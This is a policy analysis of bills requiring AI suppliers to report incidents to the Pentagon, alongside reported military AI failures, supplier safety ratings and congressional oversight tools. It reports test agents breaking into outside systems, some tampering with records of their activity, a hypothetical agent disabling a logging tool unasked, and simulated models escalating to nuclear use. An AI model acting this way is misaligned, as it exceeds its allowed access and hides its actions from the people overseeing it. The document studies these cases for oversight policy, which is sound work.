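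In section 1512 of the same document, the subcommittee told the department to aim to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which was Hegseth's own target. Its members evidently thought that incident reporting was compatible with fast deployment.

Gillibrand's S. 4656 is the most demanding of the four. The department would have to put a reporting clause into every agreement, whatever its value, under which a company develops or provides a frontier model, and add one to existing agreements within 90 days of the law's enactment. The definition includes any "other agreement", which is broad enough to cover the other transaction agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. The duty to report also covers any model the company develops, hosts or provides, so if someone at xAI altered Grok's instructions without permission, the company would have to report it even if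 the altered version ran only on X.

A supplier would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to access sensitive information, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data or safeguards. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, including deception, new abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and unauthorized autonomous action. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July 2026 would probably have fallen under the seven-day deadline. The department would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees. Members should therefore hear of stolen weights within ten days of the supplier's discovery, and of worrying behaviour within 14.

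The draft has three flaws. A model counts as "frontier" only if the defence secretary designates it, so a secretary who disliked the law could designate very few. The secretary could also add new kinds of incident, but the draft sets no deadline for reporting them. And the clause on notifying Congress refers to reports under the subsection on guidance, but suppliers would file them under the next subsection. A staff member could quickly correct the last two mistakes, but the designation problem needs a political decision.

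Suppliers would send their reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. He wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation, so companies would be reporting incidents to an official who has already used a supplier's conduct against it. The defence secretary would have to pass each report to at least six other recipients, including the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which would make it harder for one official to suppress a report or exaggerate it.

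Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, filed the mildest version in June, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The department would write explicitly voluntary guidance for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies. Suppliers would not have to report anything. The department would have to assess the risks within a year and later describe its findings to Congress.

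The Banks–Gillibrand bill combines guidance of that kind with a duty to report. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations for suppliers with AI deals of $100 million or more. Those suppliers would have to report incidents and disclose their security measures and who has access to model weights and training. The information on security and access is perhaps the most valuable part of the bill. Incident reports cover only the failures that someone noticed, but an official who reads about a company's safeguards may spot a weakness before anyone exploits it.

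| | House section 1501 (May) | S. 4656, Gillibrand (June) | Jackson amendment (June) | Banks–Gillibrand bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Not specified; suppliers may report under protection | Companies that develop or provide designated frontier models, at any contract value | Nobody | Companies with AI deals of $100 million or more |
| What they report | Harm, breaches of guardrails, poor performance, near misses, exploitable weaknesses | Theft, foreign infiltration, tampering, vulnerabilities, worrying behaviour | Nothing | Security practices, access to weights, incidents, vulnerabilities, worrying behaviour |
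| To whom | An official the secretary chooses | The under secretary for research and engineering | Not applicable | The department |
| By when | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days | Not applicable | 72 hours or 7 days; certification at least every 90 days |
| Penalty | None; bars retaliation for good-faith reports | None in the reporting section; ordinary contract remedies | None | Unclear |
| What Congress sees | Yearly report, 2027–2031 | Notice of each incident within 7 days | One report by July 1, 2028 | Unclear |

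Members of Congress would learn the most from S. 4656, because they would hear of individual incidents. The House programme would probably do more for troops, because it collects information on problems that arise in use. Each covers something the other can't, since Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude on classified networks, and a commander cannot tell when something has been stolen from the supplier. The House programme is also the only one of the four that would regularly produce something for the public, because its yearly report must be unclassified apart from an optional annex.

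### A worked example

Suppose the Banks–Gillibrand bill has become law and the regulations are in force. A developer holds an agreement worth up to $200 million, like those of July 2025. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, its security staff find that an intruder has copied the weights of its main model. The same morning, an engineer on another team notices that the model switched off a logging tool during a routine task as an agent, though nobody had told it to.

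The developer first has to work out whether the law applies to it. The agreement is worth twice the $100 million threshold if its ceiling counts as its value, but it may fall far short if only the money committed counts. Roughly $2 million has been committed to OpenAI, for example. Under the second reading, a company could have its model in daily military use and owe no reports. A supplier with several smaller deals would also need to know whether to add them together. If officials counted each agreement separately, as they do for approvals, a company could stay below the threshold by splitting its work.

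The theft of model weights is the clearest case in the bill, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of discovery. Three days is long enough to establish that the weights are gone but probably not who took them, so the first report will have little detail. The developer and officials may also disagree about what counts as discovery. If an automatic alarm sounded on Saturday and nobody read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, the developer will count from Monday and put the deadline at 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9, but an official may count from Saturday.

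The developer has longer to report the agent's behaviour. It must do so within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. If its safety team studies the logs and reaches that conclusion on Friday, March 10, the report is due on Friday, March 17, 11 days after the engineer first noticed the problem. If the team took a month to decide, the report would be due about a month and a week after the engineer noticed.

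The developer therefore has some control over its own deadline. Gillibrand's earlier draft, S. 4656, handles this better by starting the seven days when the supplier discovers behaviour that the department's guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. An agent disabling a log without permission would very likely qualify as soon as the supplier discovered it, so the report would be due on March 13.

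The developer must also certify, at least once every 90 days, that the information it has given the department is still accurate and complete. If it last certified on March 1, the next certification is due by May 30. But what it told the department in March about access to the weights may already have been wrong, and it is unclear whether the 72-hour report corrects the record or the company must certify again at once. The certification matters even if the bill has no penalty of its own, because knowingly lying to federal officials is already a crime. A manager who has to sign every three months has a personal reason to ask the security team what it has found. It is less clear what the department could do about a report that was honest but late.

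It is also unclear whether the theft counts if the intruder took only the public version of the model. The department should want to know either way, because a thief can use the public version to practise attacks that may also work on the military one.

### What suppliers already have to do

Congress had begun to address suppliers' security before any of these drafts. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026). Four of them concern suppliers or their models.

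Section 1513 comes closest to imposing a duty on suppliers. It requires the department to write cyber and physical security standards for AI, covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. Lawfare, a national security law site, noted that the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. But they may not cover other transaction agreements, which matter most here, because the department's procurement regulations do not normally govern them. The department is supposed to amend those regulations "or take other similar action", and officials could use the second phrase to include these agreements, but they are not required to.

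Section 1532 bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ban is based on where a product comes from, so an official can apply it without knowing how the product behaves.

Section 1533 created the team that must write the standard framework for assessing models. Officials must assess only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and can leave out systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and her colleagues pointed out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A model that helps a dozen officers choose targets could be exempt from the required assessment, while a widely used office chatbot would not be. The timetable is also slow, with the framework due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028, almost two and a half years after the July 2025 awards.

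Section 1535 set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including its risks. It has no staff or budget of its own and must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Senator Banks took an interest in the committee in March. It may need such attention more than anything else, because busy officials could easily hand the work to subordinates.

The department had to set up the senior committee by April 1, 2026, and the assessment team by June 1, and to update Congress on the security standards by June 16. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the senior committee existed or had met. They did not treat this as proof of a missed deadline, because the law does not require the department to announce the committee. The team and the update are also hard for outsiders to check, though members of Congress may know whether the department complied,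 because the law provides for briefings to congressional committees and not to the public.

None of these sections requires a supplier to tell the department promptly that someone has stolen its model or that the model has misbehaved. A standard clause gives defence contractors 72 hours to report many cyber incidents, but it covers defence information and the systems that hold it, and the department does not have to include it in an other transaction agreement. A developer could have the weights of a commercial model stolen without having to report the theft under that clause, because the weights contain no defence information.

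### Cost, secrecy and duplication

No large AI supplier appears to have publicly opposed these bills. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts going. Such companies may prefer to shape a reporting rule quietly, especially after seeing how Anthropic suffered for disagreeing publicly. The obvious objections still deserve serious consideration, and the sponsors answered some of them when drafting the bills.

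For the big developers, cost is the easiest objection to answer. A company that sells models to the government for $100 million can afford a few people to write reports, and the threshold in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would spare most small firms. The cost would be harder for a start-up such as Reflection to bear if one large agreement brought it under the same rules as Google. S. 4656 has no threshold, so a small developer's only protection would be the secretary's choice of which models to designate. Gillibrand would require the department to publish guidance with examples of reportable incidents, to "reduce uncertainty" and support companies that comply in good faith. But new contracts would need the reporting clause from 30 days after enactment, and the guidance would not be due until day 90.

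Reporting costs money and also takes up engineers' time, so at hour 70 they may be writing a report instead of fixing the leak. In section 1513, Congress accepted that security rules can slow AI development and told the department to weigh this against the benefits. In his May letter, Banks similarly criticized both a laissez-faire approach and "extremely heavy-handed approaches" that would hand the lead to China. An initial report that contains only what the company knows at the time, as S. 4656 allows, is a reasonable compromise.

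Suppliers have a stronger argument about secrecy. A report of an unrepaired vulnerability could show anyone who steals it how to attack the system, and under S. 4656 copies would go to several offices. Gillibrand would require the department to have procedures to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. Those procedures would have to be good, because a foreign spy service would gain more from a file of every frontier developer's weaknesses than from breaking into any one developer.

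Protecting that information creates a problem for this view, because if the reports stay inside the department, officials will know far more about suppliers but voters will know little more than they do now. The department cleared Grok despite the National Security Agency's reported concerns, and more reports to the same officials would not have changed that decision. The notice to Congress in S. 4656 therefore matters at least as much as the 72-hour deadline.

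The drafters have done least to address the objection that suppliers would have to report the same incident more than once. California and New York already have transparency requirements for frontier developers. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which concerns the tracking of AI security and safety incidents more generally. A developer whose model weights disappeared could have to send slightly different accounts to several authorities on different days. S. 4656 would require a supplier to state whether it had already reported an incident to another federal agency, but its other duties would remain in force. A single reporting form shared by the authorities would be an obvious improvement.

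A supplier might also fear that the department will use its reports against it. The D.C. Circuit reads "supply chain risk" broadly, and a report of stolen model weights could easily look like evidence of such a risk. The House subcommittee addressed this by barring adverse contract action based only on a good-faith report. The reporting section of S. 4656 has no such protection. Without it, a company's lawyers will tend to read words like "material" as narrowly as they can.

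Even honest reports would be hard to compare, because a developer with a large monitoring team will find more incidents than one that does little monitoring. Officials would do better to ask how the company found each problem, how long that took and whether it happened again than to count reports.

### Supplier reporting in the FY2027 defence bill

The Banks–Gillibrand proposal was included in the defence bill before it became a separate bill. In mid-June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to the full Senate. It includes section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", a title that almost exactly matches Vincent's description of the October bill. Banks has also described the proposal as bipartisan legislation in the NDAA. The committee included other sections headed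 "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" and "Other transaction authority reporting", so its members were seeking more information about suppliers in several ways.

The Senate failed to take up the bill on July 14, when a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22. The two senators may have introduced their separate bill in October partly to keep the proposal visible while the negotiators worked.

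On December 8, both chambers released texts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described its text as negotiated language that drew on its own bill and the one the House had passed. The House text is titled *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, called the House text the final version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had unresolved differences.

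It is not yet confirmed whether either text contains a reporting duty for AI suppliers. The Senate committee did not mention such a duty in its announcement. The House text includes several of the House subcommittee's other proposals from May, including a register of test facilities, but that is weak evidence that it also includes the subcommittee's incident programme. It is equally uncertain what happened to Jackson's amendment.

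A compromise between the chambers could easily drop the reporting duty and keep the rest. Jackson's amendment and section 1634 both provide for voluntary guidance on insider threats, and only the Senate committee's heading includes the word "reporting". If the negotiators kept only what the two share, the law would contain guidance that suppliers could ignore. Readers will need to check the text of the final act, not just the section's title, to see whether suppliers must report, how the $100 million threshold works and whether the committees receive the reports. As of December 8 the bill was not yet law, and no supplier owed the department a report under any of these proposals.

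## Whether a public safety record predicts failures in military use

Incident reports would help officials choose a supplier only if a developer's past failures predict its future ones. The letters about Grok rest on the same assumption, that careless work on a public model will probably show up in the military version. A defender of the department could reply that an intelligence officer uses a separately configured copy on a closed network, has had some training, and isn't trying to provoke the chatbot into writing something vile.

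Grok's posts of July 2025 offer evidence for both sides. xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update to the code around Grok's account on X. It said that old instructions had made the account echo extremist posts by X users for about 16 hours, and that the underlying model was not the cause. If that is accurate, a copy of Grok with no connection to X could not have failed in quite the same way. But xAI had still released the update without catching the problem, a habit that worries its critics.

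The military version is also less separate from X than the defence implies. When the department announced in December 2025 that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, it promised users "real-time global insights from the X platform". This feature of the unclassified version is useful for following events abroad, but it exposes staff to the same source of material that xAI blamed for the posts.

Whether a public failure predicts a military one depends partly on its cause. A fault in the model's training or a company's habit of releasing updates too quickly could also cause failures on a military network, but a fault in the public website probably would not. News stories rarely give enough detail to distinguish these causes, so government testers' results are better evidence than screenshots.

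### Two agency reviews of Grok

The signatories' best evidence is a classified National Security Agency review of Grok, which the Wall Street Journal reported on February 27, 2026 and Warren noted in her March letter to Hegseth. The reviewers reportedly found "particular security concerns" that other models did not share, which partly answers the complaint that critics have examined only Grok. The agency is also part of the Department of Defense and helps protect its classified systems, so it is hard to dismiss as an outside critic hostile to Musk.

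Warren also cited concerns at the General Services Administration, which buys software for the civilian government. She asked Hegseth to summarize what both agencies had found, explain how the department had dealt with each concern, and hand over their correspondence about Grok. Her request for a summary suggests that she had not read the analyses. The General Services Administration focuses mostly on ordinary office work, so its concerns are probably more relevant to GenAI.mil than to targeting.

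Outsiders can check very little of this. Warren relied on a newspaper, and the newspaper relied at least partly on people who had reviewed Grok for the government. Her letter does not specify which version of Grok the National Security Agency examined, which tests its reviewers ran or how much Grok differed from other models. The version matters because xAI replaces its models often, and a weakness in one may be gone from the next.

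"Security concerns" is also a broad phrase. It could mean the vulnerability to data poisoning that Warren's letter describes, or that xAI protects its servers badly or lets too many people alter the model. None of these problems has much to do with Grok's posts praising Hitler, so the review could be right about Grok without showing that the posts predicted them.

Another reason for caution is that officials who dislike a purchase have more reason to talk to reporters than officials who are content with it. Still, the National Security Agency's reported finding is consistent with Grok's public reputation. Because this is only one match for one company, it should shift an official's opinion somewhat but not settle the matter.

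### Outside ratings of developers

In 2025, officials could compare developers by their published safety grades as well as by their scandals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades companies on more than 30 indicators. These cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for much more powerful AI, governance and openness. In December 2024, seven months before the awards, the panel gave xAI a D-minus and Anthropic a C, the highest grade of any company.

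The institute published new grades on July 17, 2025, three days after the Pentagon's announcement. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its own ratings at the same time. It scored how well each company identifies, analyses and controls its models' risks, and rated none better than "weak".

The ratings mostly concern companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, has a test that is closer to an analyst's daily problem. The test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 factual questions and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The table shows the results for models from the four companies that won awards in July 2025.

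| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% | 48% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 51% (GPT-5.1) |
| Google | C− | C | 20% | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | D | D | 18% | 64% (Grok 4) |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated Anthropic best and xAI worst of the four companies. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google, while the Future of Life Institute put Google clearly above Meta. Since two careful groups disagreed about the order in the same week, an official shouldn't make much of a gap of a few points.

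The factual test gives less support for relying on safety records. Anthropic and OpenAI did best again, but Google's model gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer far more often than Grok did. An officer choosing between those two by safety grade would have picked the worse one for this purpose. The companies have since replaced all four models, and scores on this kind of test can change a great deal from one version to the next, whereas company safety grades changed little between July and December.

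Neither kind of comparison covered a military version of a model. The raters also relied largely on what companies publish, so a developer can improve its grade by writing a better policy before it changes anything in the laboratory. Written policies have some value, since a company is more likely to follow a plan for a dangerous model if it has written one, but grading them doesn't establish how Claude or Grok will handle a captured document.

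### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The events of summer 2026 were harder to reconcile with the grades. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that ten House members from both parties described the break-in by OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face in a September letter to their leaders. They cited an independent review of August 26, which found that hundreds of agents had taken part and that some had tampered with records of their activity. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week.

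The lawmakers also pointed to similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in those four cases.

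CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own. Google also confirmed one, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies.

The developers with the three best grades among the Pentagon's 2025 suppliers all had a serious incident within a few months, and xAI is not among the companies in these accounts. A developer that runs more risky tests, watches them closely and publishes the results will have more known incidents, so a buyer would be wrong to prefer xAI's Grok on the incident count alone.

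OpenAI did not notice the failure for a week. This delay is more informative than the number of agents involved because it shows how long a developer can miss a failure. The ten lawmakers concluded that voluntary self-reporting is not enough.

These incidents probably matter more to the Pentagon than Grok's posts do, because the department wants agents that can act on their own, and the agents in these incidents went beyond their task. Anthropic's explanation is especially relevant to armed forces, which constantly run exercises on systems made to look real. An agent that mistakes a live network for an exercise could do real damage while following its instructions. But the models in these tests had been assigned to attack computer systems, often with fewer restrictions than a customer would allow, so their behaviour doesn't show how often an agent that schedules aircraft repairs would do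 anything similar.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States. Unnamed US officials have also told several news organizations that the United States was responsible, though the military had not formally accepted responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* appeared some months after the strike.

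The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The data labelled the school as a military target because the building had once belonged to the naval base next door. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures also showed a sports field and blue and pink walls.

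Officers are supposed to check old entries against newer images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report on why that didn't happen. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform carried warnings to re-verify old information, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but the findings never reached the database. If those accounts are right, the department had software that could have prevented the strike but did not use its output.

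People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven system had included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

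This account gives AI a larger role than officials did in March, when they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The two versions are compatible, because Maven does not seem to have invented the false label but may have passed it along so quickly, and with such apparent authority, that people stopped checking. Crust News, an outlet openly hostile to the administration, says in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI in its unpublished findings.

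Those are reports about a finding, and the department had still not published the results on November 26, according to O'Connor. The state of the inquiry is also unclear from outside. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* described a CNN report that the usual intelligence review had been delayed, while Crust News wrote that nobody had ordered the review.

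None of the reports cited here traces the error at Minab to Claude, though its developer, Anthropic, is the obvious candidate for a connection. The US military had used the company's tools to help plan strikes on Iran, according to newspaper reports that The National (2026) cited in the week after the strike. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If Claude handled the entry for the school, its input would have contained the same false label that everyone else received.

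Politicians have sometimes been less careful. In their October letter to Trump, Raskin and Garcia wrote that Americans had a right to know if the military had killed children because of "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", as Wilkinson reported. Their wording was conditional, but the reporting they cited describes a targeting system working from a bad database, not a chatbot giving faulty advice. On the other side, the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he did not claim to have seen the findings. His view also leaves open how much a person can check in the time that Maven allows.

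The UN mission went further than any of this reporting, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. In its view, leaving the database out of date was worse than simple carelessness. The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility. The mission criticised the people who maintain and check data, and no rating of AI developers would have covered their work.

Armed forces also made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the Central Intelligence Agency supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, examined Maven's early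 use in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Early Maven mainly analysed images, so that result is not about language models.

Minab is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic, xAI or anyone else builds safe models, and much better evidence about how the department uses AI. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and started using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A surveillance tool had apparently identified the school, so using AI for verification could work, provided that someone has to act when the software's output conflicts with the database.

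### The ship and the false intelligence report

The second reported failure is closer to what people fear from a chatbot. The CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the military in spring 2026 and identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation.

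The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts the incident as CNN's sources described it. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst missed the error, then used AI again to format the text as a normal intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Officials found the mistake only when they examined the report more closely just before the planned boarding.

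If the sources are right, the fault here started in the model, which invented an answer, an error AI researchers call a hallucination. Human checking then failed once and worked once. The analyst should have compared the conclusion with the manifest, and whoever approved the report should probably have asked where the conclusion came from. The second use of AI made their job harder, because a false claim in the standard format looks as though somebody has already checked it.

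*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes one source who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement of what China might have done. All the sources were anonymous, and Central Command did not immediately comment. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons were suitably cautious when they requested an investigation, writing of a "potential" hallucination in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026).

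*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter hostile to AI targeting, reports that CNN did not name the chatbot or establish whether a company or the government had built it. The timing doesn't identify it either, because by spring the department was already replacing Claude with other models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the mistake came from a developer with good safety grades or bad ones, which would be the most useful fact for a buyer. It would be wrong to enter the mistake on any company's record.

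The sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no shared rules for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. Without such rules, officials may not record which model produced a false claim. The most valuable addition to the evidence on this question would be the name of the ship's chatbot, whether the department discloses it privately or publicly, because the ship's case is the only reported one in which a chatbot itself seems to have invented the error.

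### Experiments on models and their users

Researchers have tried to use simulations to study AI models' military decisions before accidents happen. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to do from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

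The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. That change is perhaps the most relevant finding for a buyer, because it shows that a model can produce reassuring test results and then behave quite differently after a small change to the task.

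Payne's results suggest that a good safety grade does not guarantee restraint in a setting the developer may never have tested, but they don't show that any of these models would start a nuclear war. The models were in a recognisable simulation in which no one would die, they had no human advisers to argue with, and the ladder listed nuclear use as one more option. The department says it uses AI to support commanders, not to replace presidents. The study also can't test whether safety records predict failures, because all three models came from companies with better grades than xAI and Payne did not include Grok.

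The ship incident raises the separate question of whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants answered puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with people who had no assistant, and incorrect advice lowered it by 15 points.

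In March 2026, Defense One connected this work with intelligence analysis and cited a Princeton study in which a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users gave them false confidence. But the participants in the Wharton experiments were solving short puzzles for small stakes and had no training in assessing intelligence. The experiments don't show whether experienced analysts would do better because they know the subject, or worse because they are tired and have many more reports to read.

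A department could buy from the developer with the better record and still end up with more errors in its reports, because users may check a more reliable model less carefully. In a hypothetical case, one model gives 20 wrong answers in every 1,000, and its users, who don't trust it much, catch 90% of them, so two errors get through. A better model gives only 10 wrong answers in every 1,000, but its users have come to rely on it and catch half, so five get through.

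Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, made a related point to O'Connor. In his view, the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features in AI tools that would help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, was more worried that operators have very little time to review each target.

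### A test that would settle the question

The department could use existing scientific methods to find out whether safety records predict failures in military use. Before any testing, officials would rank the developers by their public records, using fixed criteria such as outside grades, known incidents and how quickly each company noticed them. They would write down the ranking so that nobody could adjust it once the results were known.

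Testers would then give trained analysts the versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that military staff use or would use, with their real settings but without naming the supplier. Another group of analysts would work without AI. Everyone would get the same realistic cases with known answers, including some traps. One case might involve a building that satellite images show to be a school but a database lists as a barracks. Another might include a cargo manifest with an ambiguous machine part. The testers would count the model's errors and, separately, the errors that remained in the analysts' final reports.

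A single round with only four developers would prove little. There are 24 ways to rank four companies, so a useless ranking would match the results perfectly by chance about 4% of the time, and a partial match would be much more common. The department would have to repeat the exercise with new versions and different kinds of work. It would also have to record the rate of errors per 100,000 requests in real use, because a model available to three million people will produce more errors in total than one used by a dozen officers.

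If developers with poor records still did worse after the department had configured their models and trained its staff, officials would have good reason to mark a company down for something like Grok's posts. If the differences shrank to almost nothing, officials should spend less effort on chatbots' reputations and more on old databases and hurried checks. It is also quite possible that public records predict some failures, such as leaks and weak resistance to tampering, but not how often a model misreads a manifest. In that case, a supplier's record should count heavily when the department decides who may connect to a classified network, and much less when it decides which model an analyst should use there.

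## What Congress can compel the Pentagon to disclose

Members of Congress could ask the department to run a test like that and show them the results. Officials might have to comply, depending on who asks and under which law. So far, most questions about AI suppliers have come from members who could not compel a reply. Congress's tools for compelling one mostly work after the department has signed a contract.

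### Nine tools compared

| Tool | Who may use it | Legal force | Before or after an award | What it has produced on commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | None by itself | Either, usually after | No known public reply to the four letters about Grok |
| Briefing | Any member may ask | None, unless a law requires the briefing | Either | Unknown, because most are private |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Lying is a crime, but a witness who comes voluntarily can avoid a question | Usually after | Testimony in May 2026 on contract terms and speed, with little on testing |
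| Subpoena | A committee or, under many committees' rules, its chair | Binding, but slow to enforce | Either | None known |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | None, but it delays the nominee | Either | None known |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress by law; committee leaders by request | Access to agency records and some suppliers' records; recommendations not binding | After | Reports in April and October 2026 |
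| Inspector general's investigation | The inspector general decides; any member may ask | Access to department records, with exceptions; can subpoena suppliers | Usually after | A 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office |
| Required report or notice | Both chambers, by passing a law | Binding | Before, for prototype agreements above $500 million | None required in advance for the July 2025 awards |
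| Condition on funding | Both chambers, by passing a law | Binding | Either | None known that depends on a supplier's safety record |

Briefings can be more candid than letters, because officials can discuss classified material in private. But the public gets no record of them, and a member who hears something alarming may not be free to repeat it. Hearings are public, but each member usually has only a few minutes, which a witness can easily use up.

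### Why a letter can go unanswered

In May 2017 the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its official legal advice, wrote a short opinion for the White House counsel, Don McGahn. The Justice Department (2017) said that only the House, the Senate, their committees and subcommittees, or the chairs of those committees and subcommittees can conduct oversight. Other members, including ranking members, may ask for information, and the executive branch "may respond at its discretion". It has no duty to accommodate their requests, and no one can enforce them through a subpoena or contempt proceedings.

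None of the 17 Democrats who signed the letters about Grok chaired a committee, so on that view Hegseth owed them no reply, even though Senator Elizabeth Warren sat on the Armed Services Committee.

Hardly anyone disputes the opinion's claim that a lone member cannot issue a subpoena. Its claim that such a member isn't conducting oversight is more contentious. The angriest response came from Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, though the opinion did not threaten his own requests. In a letter to President Trump, Grassley called the opinion's distinction between oversight and other requests "nonsense" and wrote that members need information to do their constitutional work whether or not they are chairs.

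Grassley then used a hold. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, so a senator who refuses consent can make the majority use scarce time on a nomination. In the Congressional Record's *Volume 163, Number 105* (2017), he said he would object to a quick vote on Steven Engel, Trump's choice to run the Office of Legal Counsel, until Engel answered his questions about the opinion. Engel came to accept that every member can conduct oversight, according to FAS's *OLC Nominee* (2017). POGO's *End to Limits Placed On Congressional Oversight?* reported that in late July the White House's head of legislative affairs assured Grassley that the administration would not follow the opinion when responding to members.

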